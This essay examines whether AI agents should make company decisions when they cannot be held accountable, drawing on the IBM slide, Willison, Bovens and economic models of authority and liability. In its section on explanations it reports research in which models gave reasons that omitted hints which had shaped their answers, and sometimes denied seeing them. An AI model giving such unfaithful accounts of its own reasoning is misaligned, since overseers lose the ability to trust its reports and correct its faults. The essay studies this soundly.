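# Accountability as a barrier to giving AI systems decision-making authority in companies

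## Where the argument comes from and what its terms mean

"A computer can never be held accountable" is the first line of a slide reportedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course. The second line is the conclusion that a computer "must never make a management decision". Engineers, managers and bloggers now quote the slide in discussions of artificial intelligence to summarize an argument about who should have the power to make decisions in a company. When a manager decides badly, the company can dismiss the manager, and in serious cases a court can impose a penalty. The argument is that software should not make these decisions because nobody can dismiss or penalize it.

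The argument matters more in practice now that companies use AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools rather than only giving advice. An agent can read a customer's complaint, look up the order and refuse the refund before any employee sees the case.

### The slide and Simon Willison

Little is known about the slide's history. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, collected the available evidence in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025). He believes the image first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by @bumblebike, who said it came from internal training in 1979. Jonty Wareing, who answered Willison's request for information, reported that someone had found the page among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. Wareing also wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where a staff member searched the collection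 several times without finding a copy. That counts only slightly against the story, since IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

The attribution therefore rests on a photograph and one person's account. It may well be right, but Willison's search found no evidence that the sentence was ever company policy. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's own website, opens with the sentence and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual". It then answers "Maybe" to whether AI should make management decisions and "Almost certainly" to whether it will make some of them.

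Willison takes the line more seriously. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025), Willison complained about junior engineers who hand their colleagues huge, untested patches of machine-written code and leave the reviewers to find the faults. Willison does not object to machine-written code but argues that a computer cannot be accountable for it, so the "human in the loop", the person who supervises the system, must be. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Willison added that a coding agent has no professional reputation.

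On 12 July 2026, Willison extended the argument from code to roles in organisations. In *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, Willison (2026) wrote that an AI agent should never be a project's directly responsible individual, the one named person who answers for its success or failure, because people "can take accountability for their actions where machines cannot". Willison also refers to the IBM slide. The post is only a few sentences long and presents the view more as something that "feels uniquely human" than as a worked-out case.

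Willison took the definition from GitLab's *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, a page in the software company's staff handbook. According to GitLab, Apple coined the term for the person who is ultimately accountable. That person doesn't have to do the work, so an AI agent could carry out nearly all of a project under a human DRI without breaking Willison's rule. The DRI has the final say and usually takes the blame when things go wrong. GitLab's example is Scott Forstall, the Apple executive who had to resign after refusing to sign a letter of apology for the company's error-ridden Maps app.

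### One throat to choke

Technology buyers have a cruder expression, "one throat to choke", for the party they can blame. Forrester's *One Hand To Shake Beats One Throat To Choke*, an analyst's post from the Covid-19 pandemic, explains that customers often prefer to buy from a single vendor for this reason. The analyst dislikes the phrase because a customer who starts out with such language has already made the relationship hostile. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the arrangement, in which a prime contractor is responsible for the whole product, including the parts that its subcontractors supply. The firm warns that this arrangement breaks down with AI products. The seller of a chatbot often builds it on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, and may refuse to take responsibility for what that model produces.

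In this usage, the "throat to choke" is a company. If a shop buys an AI agent to handle refunds from a vendor that takes responsibility for it, the shop has its throat to choke, even if no human ever decides a refund. People who use the phrase want someone to answer for the result, which is a weaker demand than Willison's or the one on the slide. That demand alone is no reason to require that whoever answers for a decision also make it.

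### What accountability is

In ordinary speech, "accountable" can mean honest, transparent, obedient, liable or simply good. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, compared the word's everyday use to a dustbin of good intentions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union, he wanted a definition narrow enough that an observer could check whether it applied. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify some conduct, and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

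Suppose a customer returns a faulty kettle. The shop's rules entitle the customer to a refund, but a clerk misreads the date of purchase and refuses. The customer complains, and a supervisor makes the clerk explain the refusal. The supervisor can ask how the mistake happened, decide that it was careless, and issue a warning. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, even if the supervisor lets the matter drop, because Bovens requires that a sanction be possible, not that it be used. If no sanction were possible, the clerk would only be volunteering information. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because forums, such as the supervisor here, also reward good conduct, and partly because an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, can often get redress without any formal power to punish.

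If an AI agent took the clerk's place, the supervisor could still ask for a reason and get one, and could still judge the refusal to be wrong. But a warning would have no consequences for the agent, which has no wage, job or reputation to lose. The clerk also owes the supervisor an explanation under a contract of employment, and it is hard to say in what sense the agent would owe one. On Bovens's definition, then, the slide's first line looks right about such an agent.

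Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, thinks the slide is basically wrong. A company can monitor a computer constantly and rewrite or discard it when it misbehaves, but an employer can't alter the brain of an employee who keeps giving wrong answers. Masley had seen the slide going round after a Waymo self-driving car ran over a cat in San Francisco, and replies that human drivers probably hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, often driving off before anyone can read the number plate. Masley suggests that people really use the slide to mean that nobody can *socially punish* a computer. Masley grants this but thinks it matters little, because social punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behaviour. A reader's reply to the post raises a different worry, that a human driver's explanation for hitting the cat has some basis in what the driver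 was thinking, whereas an AI system would produce a plausible story unconnected to its actual computation.

Much of the disagreement is about what "accountability" means. Masley describes what Bovens calls control, which means having power over someone or something and includes giving orders and setting rules in advance. Accountability is the form of control that works through explanation and judgement. A shop that rewrites its refund agent's instructions controls the agent, even if the agent has given no account of itself. A reader can therefore accept everything Masley says about how correctable computers are and still accept the slide's first line. In the Waymo example, the company answers for the cat, rather than the car. Bad publicity costs Waymo money, as Masley points out, and so gives the company a reason to improve its cars.

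Bovens's definition allows for this, because an organisation can be the actor. It also allows for what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people have handled a decision that an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. A forum can then call to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual for their own part. In the kettle example, this could mean the shop, its head of customer service, anyone on the returns team, or separately the employee who wrote the refund rules and the engineer who connected the agent to the payment system. The agent doesn't have to answer in any of these cases. So somebody can be accountable for the refusal even though nobody can hold the agent accountable. In practice, though, nobody may end up accountable. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, says that "shared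 accountability often leads to no accountability".

The slide is about whether anyone can *hold* a computer accountable, while Willison writes of people who *take* accountability. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call an actor to account, from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials and organisations. Taking accountability sounds closer to the virtue. An AI agent could imitate it quite well, for example by apologising gracefully for a mistake, but its supervisor would be no better able to hold it accountable.

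The DRI also fits the mechanism awkwardly. GitLab tells its staff that DRIs "do not owe anyone an explanation for their decisions", while Bovens makes the duty to explain the core of accountability. GitLab's co-founder Sid Sijbrandij is mainly concerned with explanations to colleagues. He says that if a DRI has to convince everyone who offered an opinion, people start running projects in secret. A DRI's superiors may still want an explanation when a project fails. But in GitLab's description, DRIs are accountable mostly because they may face consequences if a project fails, and that is the part of Bovens's definition that an AI agent most plainly fails to meet.

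### Liability, blame and authority

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. The shop owes the customer $80 whether a clerk or an AI agent refused the refund. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, and the firm that built the system is its developer. The two can agree by contract how to share liability for the cost of an error, without deciding whether anyone behaved badly. The clerk can be accountable without being liable, for example by getting a warning but not having to pay the $80.

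Moral responsibility concerns whether blame would be fair. If the clerk had relied on a printed sheet that gave the wrong return period, the supervisor could still demand an explanation and the shop would still owe the money, but blaming the clerk would be unfair. An essay that the website AIhub published in August 2026 uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between moral agents, who have duties and can bear responsibility, and moral patients, who can suffer harm but cannot answer for anything. The essay traces part of the confusion about AI to the word "autonomy". For Immanuel Kant, it meant the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, which is the basis of moral responsibility. Engineers mean only that a machine runs without a person directing it from moment to moment. A refund agent can be autonomous in the engineers' sense without being something anyone could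 fairly blame. If no person is fairly to blame either, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, even though the customer is still owed $80.

Authority concerns who decides, and it can be formal or real. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the formal right. For example, the shop might require a supervisor's sign-off, meaning a named person's recorded approval, before any refusal takes effect. If the agent proposes 300 refusals a day and the supervisor approves each one after a few seconds, the supervisor has all of the formal authority but the agent has most of the real authority. If the supervisor begins to read the files and overturn the bad refusals, real authority moves back to the supervisor, although the shop's rules have not changed. The slide's "management decision" could refer to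 either kind of authority, so a company can comply with the slide on one reading and violate it on the other.

Authority and accountability can belong to different people even when no AI is involved. For a few large projects, such as a pricing change, GitLab lets someone other than the directly responsible individual (DRI) make the final decision, but the DRI is still accountable for carrying it out successfully.

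### Three claims

With the terms apart, the argument turns out to contain three claims that people often run together:

1. Nobody can hold an AI system accountable.
2. Therefore an AI system should not make decisions on an organisation's behalf.
3. Therefore companies will not let it make them.

Neither the slide nor Willison's post about DRIs, which says an agent should never be one, contains a forecast of what companies will do. Others do make that forecast, including the developer Hartley Brody, who expects organisations to keep working at human speed because someone still has to decide what software to build, talk to customers and keep the service running. Brody cites the slide, by way of Willison, as a further consideration. Bonderud's article begins with the same quotation, but its "almost certainly" is a forecast in the opposite direction.

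Each "therefore" needs an extra premise. The first, from the claim that an AI system cannot be held accountable to a ban on its deciding, assumes that whoever decides must also answer for the decision. The shop might reject that assumption and let the agent decide refunds while the head of customer service answers for them, much as a minister answers to parliament for the work of civil servants. The second, from the ban to the forecast, assumes that companies will respect the ban, or that courts, insurers, customers or their own caution will make them.

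The claims also need different evidence. If a thousand shops gave AI agents final authority over refunds, that would count against the forecast, but the shops might still be wrong to do it. A shop that keeps its clerks doesn't necessarily support the forecast, because it may only think that the agent makes too many mistakes, an objection that a better agent would remove. Clearer support would come from a shop that believes the agent is as accurate as the clerk, and cheaper, but keeps the clerk so that someone can answer for the refusals.

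## Why being punishable might matter for holding authority

The argument that an AI system should not make decisions because nobody can hold it accountable needs a reason why the decision-maker should be the one held accountable. The most practical reason is that accountability is useful to a firm. Employees are more careful when they can be dismissed, and dismissal removes those who keep making mistakes. When employees have to explain their decisions, the firm can more easily find out what went wrong. Someone also has to compensate customers who are harmed, and angry outsiders want someone to blame. A firm that hands decisions to an AI agent loses these benefits only if it can't get them from the agent or in some other way.

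### Care and the threat of dismissal

Lui argues in a short blog post, *Leaders trust people, not AI, to be accountable*, that people keep their promises at work partly because losing their income would hurt. An AI system doesn't feel that kind of pain. Economists developed a more precise version of this idea long before anyone applied it to software.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) examines how a government should pay officials who might take bribes. One solution it proposes is to monitor the officials and pay them enough to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose an inspector can take a $1,000 bribe and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The threat of dismissal deters the inspector only if the job is worth over $10,000 more to them than their next best option.

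Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, applied similar reasoning to ordinary jobs. A worker who could walk into an identical job the next morning would lose nothing by getting fired. In their model, a worker makes an effort only if

q × (V_E − V_U) ≥ e

where q is the chance per week that the employer catches a worker who is slacking, V_E is the value to the worker of having the job, V_U is the value of being unemployed, and e is what a week's effort costs the worker. If effort costs a clerk $100 a week and the shop has a 2% chance each week of catching a slacker, the job must be worth at least $5,000 more to the clerk than unemployment. Firms raise wages to create that gap. But when they all do so, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment is what makes dismissal frightening.

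For an AI agent that handles refunds, the left side of the condition is zero, because the agent loses nothing if it is dismissed. But e is roughly zero as well. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) points out that AI systems have no significant effort costs once someone has built them. The condition therefore holds without any threat, and the firm doesn't need the threat of dismissal to make the agent work. The agent may still have the wrong objective, which the paper recognises as a real difficulty. If the shop's instructions reward closing complaints quickly, the agent may refuse too many refunds. No wage or warning would change that, so someone has to notice the problem and rewrite the instructions.

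Punishment also does less to keep human employees honest than the argument suggests. On the simplest theory, a firm should punish heavily and hardly monitor at all. If ordinary management catches one thief in a hundred, the firm could make each recruit deposit a bond worth a hundred times what there is to steal, and spend nothing on surveillance. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) asks why firms don't do this. About 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and the Bank of America had 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 credit card staff. Companies checked every expense claim, rather than checking a few and punishing cheats severely. According to the paper, the most plausible explanations are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishment damages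 morale. Employers, then, already get much of their employees' good conduct by monitoring them, and they can monitor software too, without any loss of morale.

### Reputation and Willison's unread code

Fear of losing a good reputation can work in the same way as fear of losing a job. This fear was central to what Willison said in the spring of 2026 on Heavybit's *Ep. #9, The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*, a podcast episode about software development. When he was an engineering manager at larger organisations, if another team gave him a service for resizing images, he would read the documentation, start using the service, and look at the code only if something went wrong. He said he could trust the team because bad work would harm its professional reputation.

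Willison now treats coding agents much the same way, and it makes him uncomfortable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no reputation to lose and "can't take accountability for what it's done". Yet he no longer reads every line it writes, even for software that other people will use. He is confident, for example, that it will correctly write routine web code that runs a database query and returns the results. He still reviews anything related to security.

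Willison hasn't broken his own rule, since he still answers for the code. But he now answers for code he hasn't read, and he decides what to leave unread based on how reliable the agent is and how much damage a mistake could do, not on whether the agent is accountable.

A team's reputation helps colleagues predict how it will perform and gives the team a reason not to let them down. An agent's track record can serve the first purpose, since a hundred successful database queries are decent evidence about the next one. But that record is more fragile than a team's. Willison had learned to trust Claude 4.6 when version 4.7 came out, and he didn't know how long it would take to trust the new one not to make strange mistakes. When Joe Ruscio, the podcast's host, said that models are very happy to apologise for their errors, Willison replied that this told him nothing.

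Other signs of care have become less reliable too. A project with a hundred recorded changes, good documentation and thorough tests used to show that its author had taken care, but Willison can now produce one in half an hour. He would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for two weeks. He suggests that the equivalent for a large company buying a customer database is knowing that at least two other giant companies have used it successfully for six months.

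Anthropic still has a reputation at stake, because it would lose customers if Claude Code became unreliable. That gives it a reason to improve the agent's average performance, but very little reason to worry about a single query at one firm. The other team's concern for its reputation was useful to Willison at that level.

### Replacing and correcting software

Dismissal also protects a firm from a careless clerk whom no threat would improve. Software seems to have the advantage here, and this is the strongest part of Masley's objection to the IBM slide. He imagines a company with 20 million representatives, a few of whom give customers terrible advice. The company could not replace 20 million people to fix this, but it could replace every copy of a chatbot. If the shop sacks the clerk who misread the date on the kettle receipt, the other clerks carry on, while a correction to the agent reaches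 every copy at once. Masley adds that society is already more lenient with people, since a drunk driver in Florida who kills someone can eventually drive again if they had no previous conviction for drunk driving.

Masley treats punishment as only a means to better behaviour. One of his readers goes further and says that training an AI system is the same as holding it accountable. On this view, anyone who wants more than that wants revenge on something that feels nothing.

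This argument is good from the firm's position but weaker for people outside it. Another reader replies that if engineers had written a self-driving car's software line by line, they could point to the faulty line and trust the repair. With a system that learned from data, the developer can retrain it until it passes the tests without knowing whether the fault is gone or has only moved to untested cases. Customers know even less. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that the organisations that deploy AI systems also decide what evidence to keep. A customer whose refund the agent refused may have only the shop's word that the problem has been fixed.

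But outsiders have never been well placed to judge how firms deal with their staff either. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that it usually costs outsiders more than the employer to observe a worker's effort, and that job applicants can't tell whether earlier dismissals were fair. When the shop sacks a clerk, the customer learns only that the clerk has gone, not whether the replacement is any better. An independent tester could at least run a few thousand sample complaints through the corrected version of an AI agent and count the wrong refusals. So the reply to Masley is a good reason to demand outside testing and proper records, but a poor reason to insist on a human clerk.

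### Explanations

When a supervisor asks an AI agent why it refused a refund, the agent will give a reason. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the supervisor may have a record from the time of the decision. But that record may be wrong about what caused the refusal.

Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, for example by attributing one of the answers to an authority, and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models often followed such hints and gave reasons that never mentioned them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) covers cases in which models corrected a mistake internally but left it in the written steps. How faithful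 the explanations are depends on the model and the task. In one experiment, models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, though it tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

An unfaithful explanation can do more harm than none. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that detects a cyclist but misclassifies them as a static sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed that reasoning would look for the fault in the wrong place.

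How much this matters to a firm depends on what it wants the explanation for. A customer who disputes a refusal wants to know the grounds, perhaps that the purchase was 45 days ago and the limit is 30. Anyone can check that against the receipt, whatever happened inside the agent. An engineer who wants to prevent the next mistake needs the real cause, and the agent's own account is weak evidence of it. But the engineer can run the same case again with one detail changed, which a supervisor can't do with a clerk. If the agent refuses the refund under one surname and grants it under another, the engineer learns that the surname affected the decision, which an agent's or a clerk's own account might not have revealed. The experiments that showed the models' explanations to be unreliable used essentially this method.

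### Paying for the harm

A clerk's savings would cover little of a serious claim, so human decision-makers may never have contributed much to compensation. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of people and firms that cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

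In Shavell's model, a party that might cause an accident can take more or less care. Care costs x and reduces the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident does harm L. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)L

that is, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, where a party pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, a party with assets y smaller than L instead minimises x + p(x)y (if it is neutral towards risk). It therefore takes too little care.

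Suppose a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It would prevent $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a party with only $30,000 that must pay for any accident it causes would reduce its own expected loss by just $1,500, so it wouldn't take the precaution. A negligence rule, under which only careless parties pay, gives a stronger incentive. The same party would then take the precaution, because spending $2,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $3,000. A party with no assets would take no precautions under either rule.

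An AI agent has no assets, so if the agent itself were the liable party, a victim would have nothing to collect. One remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to someone who has money and can control the party causing the harm, as the law does when it makes employers liable for their employees. A shop is liable whether a clerk or an AI agent makes the mistake, so replacing the clerk with an agent barely reduces a customer's chance of compensation. Shavell also discusses criminal penalties, and there the replacement does make a difference, because prison can deter a person who has no money to lose but there is no equivalent for an agent. The managers who deployed the agent can still go to prison.

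The problem comes back if the deployer is itself short of money. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A company with very little capital could in principle take a similar risk with AI agents, which would let it make far more decisions than it could afford to pay people to make. Shavell's other remedies include minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and compulsory insurance, though insurance can make a firm less careful if the insurer can't see what precautions it takes.

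Some writers would rather make the agent punishable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, held in something like an escrow account. That would pay victims, but only the people who put up the money would become more careful. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and argues that the law will have to give AI agents incentives of their own. It compares a law without such incentives to a legal system that could hold Walmart liable for an employee's murderous rampage but could do nothing to the employee.

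To sanction an AI agent, a court must be able to identify it and find it again later. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* acknowledges that an agent under sanction might copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. The pseudonymous blogger dr0l3 argues in *The limits of AI* that you can't sue an AI because every copy of a model is identical and the developer can replace them all, which leaves nothing unique and lasting to sue. Agents with stable identities and their own money may exist one day. For now, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* says, liability reaches an agent's action "through the organization, not through the model's own future". Because the organisation is liable, it has to set controls before the agent acts, such as a limit on the refunds the agent can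 issue or refuse alone.

### Someone to blame

Software is worst at satisfying outsiders who want someone to blame. A shop can retire its refund agent after a scandal, but hardly anyone will feel that the agent has been punished. The company can still take the blame, as in Masley's Waymo example, where the operator's brand is displayed prominently on the car. This works as long as the company doesn't use the software as an excuse and become an accountability sink, where customers can't reach anyone who can change the decision.

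A firm can also keep a person on staff to be held accountable. Lui quotes Sean Goedecke's prediction that even when language models have replaced almost every engineer, companies will keep at least one to "launder their promises and plans into human-legible commitments". Some people would keep their jobs under this arrangement but would no longer make the decisions.

dr0l3 sees a limit to this arrangement. Whoever is responsible for an AI system has to understand it well enough to notice when something is going wrong, and one person can understand only so much. Human comprehension therefore slows delegation down without stopping it. That seems right about people who want to do the job properly. But a firm can appoint someone who signs everything and understands little of it, and the firm may not mind until something goes badly wrong.

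### Who really decides

Economists have a model of the manager who signs everything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider a boss who has the right to choose between projects and a subordinate who investigates them. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A boss who knows the facts picks the best project, worth B. A boss who doesn't know them approves whatever the subordinate suggests, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the boss on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of the boss's own investigation, the boss can expect

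E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The second term covers the decisions over which the subordinate has real authority. If the shop's supervisor has time to study a tenth of the refund files and the agent always has a recommendation, E is 0.1 and the agent decides the other 90%. Overload and urgency both move more decisions into the second term. Aghion and Tirole show that the best-designed organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded, so overload need not be a sign of bad management.

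Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving a subordinate *formal* authority is to motivate them. Someone who knows that the boss can't overrule a good proposal will work harder on it. An AI agent doesn't need this motivation, so a firm loses almost nothing by leaving the formal right to decide with a supervisor. That is a reason not to read too much into a policy that says a human makes the final decision.

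Athey and colleagues adapted this model to study how an AI system affects a human's effort. In their version, the AI system finds the firm's best option with probability E at no extra cost, and a human employee finds an option with probability e by making an effort. The better the AI system is, the less often the employee's work affects the result, so the employee makes less effort. The employee tries harder when holding the authority to decide, but even then is tempted to rely on a good AI system, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel".

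In a simple case of the model, where the AI system has authority, the employee's effort works out as e = 1 − E. If the best option is worth $100 to the firm and the employee's favourite is worth $90, the firm expects

100E + 90(1 − E)²

With no AI system, this comes to $90. With one that finds the best option half the time, it falls to $72.50, because the employee halves their effort. The AI system has to succeed about 89% of the time for the firm to get back to $90, and a perfect one brings the full $100. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size, because this version generously assumes that the employee always finds an option when working alone.

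In the model, a firm might do better with an AI system that is deliberately less reliable than it could be, so that employees stay alert. It might even choose an "antagonistic" one, whose suggestions employees dislike so much that they do their own research to avoid them. But if the AI system is reliable enough, or the employee's interests differ enough from the firm's, the firm should give the AI system the authority.

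Nobody in this model gets punished. When the employee keeps authority, it is because having it makes them work harder. This is a reason for human authority that doesn't depend on accountability, and it gets weaker as AI systems improve.

The model also suggests a problem with holding a human reviewer accountable for an agent's decisions. If the agent is right 99 times out of 100, a supervisor who approves everything unread will be too. The shop will rarely catch the supervisor slacking, so q in Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition is small, and the threat of dismissal deters much less just when the temptation to stop reading is greatest. Willison worries about a similar problem in his own work. Each time an agent writes correct code that he hasn't monitored closely, the risk grows that he will trust it at the wrong moment later, which he calls a "normalization of deviance".

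### A worked example

A hypothetical example can show how much a firm might pay to keep a human involved in its decisions. The firm makes 10,000 decisions a year and loses $500 on each wrong one. A human costs $20 a decision and gets 2% of them wrong. An AI system costs $1 a decision and gets 1% wrong. The firm could also pay someone $4 a decision to review the AI system's work, which would halve its errors.

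| | Cost of deciding | Cost of review | Errors | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $200,000 | none | 200 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| AI system alone | $10,000 | none | 100 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| AI system with review | $10,000 | $40,000 | 50 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The human's accountability would have to be worth more than $240,000 a year, or $24 a decision, to justify choosing the human over the AI system alone. The AI system could make mistakes in 5.8% of cases, nearly three times the human rate, and still cost no more than the human.

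Review costs $40,000 and prevents 50 errors, which is $800 per error prevented. Each error costs $500, so the firm saves money by skipping review. Review would save money if each error cost more than $800.

The firm can also review only some cases. An average of $500 may include thousands of trivial errors and a few disastrous ones. If the chance of error is the same in every case, the firm should review those in which a mistake would cost more than $800 and let the rest through. Willison does roughly this when he reads the security code and skips the database queries.

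The example also assumes the reviewer keeps paying attention. If the reviewer gets bored and catches a quarter of the errors instead of half, each prevented error costs $1,600.

A more serious omission is that an AI system's errors may be correlated. Two hundred human mistakes will probably be scattered across the year and the staff. An AI system might work well for months and then, after a faulty update, get every case wrong for two weeks. That would be about 385 errors costing some $190,000, nearly four times the table's figure for the whole year. Masley admires how easily AI systems can be corrected, but copies share faults for the same reason they share repairs. Clustered errors are also easier to spot, though. Reviewing one decision in 20 would cost only $2,000 a year and would probably reveal a failure of that size within a day or two.

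The law and the firm's reputation can change the result too. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proposes a model in which an AI system replaces a person only if it is still cheaper after adding the costs of unreliability, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation. In the example, having a person review the AI system's decisions adds $15,000 a year, so an expected fine of more than that for operating without review would be enough to make the firm pay for the review. Bringing back the human decision-maker would take much larger penalties, of more than $225,000 a year for using an AI system even with review.

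Finally, the $500 is only what an error costs the firm. Suppose that each error does $1,000 of harm, and customers bear half of it because few of them complain. Review would then prevent $50,000 of harm for $40,000, so it would be worth doing. But the firm would save only $25,000, so it would leave the AI system to decide alone. It would be making the same mistake as Shavell's party with too few assets, even though it could easily afford to pay.

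## Why missing accountability might speed delegation up

A manager who makes an unpopular decision usually has to face the people it hurts. If an AI system makes the decision, the manager may be able to tell them that it was out of anyone's hands. On this theory, companies will delegate some decisions to AI systems because nobody can hold the systems accountable. Another theory is that competition will push companies to delegate, because a firm that pays a person to answer for each decision has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and may lose its customers to that rival. If either theory is right, companies will let computers make management decisions even though, as the IBM slide says, a computer can never be held accountable.

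### Accountability sinks

The economist Davies (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine*, examines why large organisations produce results that nobody in them claims to want. Part of the answer is the accountability sink, an arrangement that leaves no reachable person able to answer for a decision or change it. *Why accountability is an increasingly elusive endeavour* (Today in the Markets) retells one of Davies's examples, an overbooked flight. The airline removes the passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer miles. The employee who removes them didn't set the policy and can't change it. Even a passenger who could phone the chief executive would get nowhere, because the chief executive could also say it was company policy.

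The shop from the earlier examples could easily build a sink like this. A director who wants to spend less on refunds sets a strict time limit on returns, and the shop writes it into a procedure that allows no exceptions. A customer with a good excuse complains to a clerk, who sympathises but can't override the procedure and has nobody to pass the complaint to. The director sees lower costs and no angry customers, and keeps the limit.

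Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies as writing that a sink "has to break a link", so that the reactions of the people affected no longer influence the system. In the essay's own example, an executive at a hotel company cuts the cleaning staff. A guest whose room isn't ready can get a voucher from the desk clerk but has no way to tell the executive what the cut has done.

None of this requires AI, but an AI agent could make a sink deeper. A rule book covers only the cases its writers foresaw, so companies have needed employees with some discretion to deal with the rest. An agent can deal with many of those cases too, so the shop can do without the last people who might have made an exception. If the director wants to know about complaints, an agent could instead record every one and send a summary each Friday, which would repair the link more cheaply than a team of clerks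 could.

Some writers think people do this deliberately. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses "agency laundering" for the wrong of obscuring one's own responsibility by inserting a technology into a decision. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes "moral outsourcing", in which decision-makers rely on seemingly objective AI recommendations to distance themselves from accountability. In Davies's account, nobody needs such a motive, and the director may only have wanted to save money. Davies says in a podcast interview, New Books Network's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, that a system "is not conscious and so does not have incentives", but that it responds to stimuli in consistent ways.

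Managers who want to avoid blame would choose AI systems for their most unpopular decisions. Accountability sinks that form by accident would instead appear wherever a company had cut the staff who used to handle exceptions, whether or not the decisions were unpopular.

An accountability sink protects managers from complaints much better than it protects the company from legal liability. If the kettle was faulty and the customer was within the time limit, the shop owes the $80 no matter how hard it is to reach anyone. So sinks should work best where the harm is too small to sue over, or where the company behaved badly but within its rights.

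### Moral crumple zones and meat shields

Few people will accept company policy as an explanation for a fatal accident. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

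One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot can't work without them, so it handed control to the pilots. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the plane stalled. The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down, and for more than a minute the pilots had enough height to recover easily. But the nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

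French investigators listed several causes, including the plane's feedback to its crew and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish also points to the rules for certifying autopilots, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard only the pilots could have failed, although both junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbuses and had little practice flying by hand.

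The pilots did make the fatal error, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer. But she objects that blaming them alone lets the designers, managers and regulators escape responsibility. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't establish how often this happens. She also describes a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. The public blamed the software and its manufacturer rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. Investigators also had months to find the fault before the story became public. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which someone was sitting at the controls.

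Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer, predicts that companies will employ some people, "though perhaps not explicitly", as "meat shields" who are accountable for the machine-learning systems they supervise and take the blame for those systems' mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kingsbury's examples include the people Meta hires to review its automated moderation, lawyers whom courts penalise for filing a language model's falsehoods, data protection officers, and subcontractors whom a company can blame.

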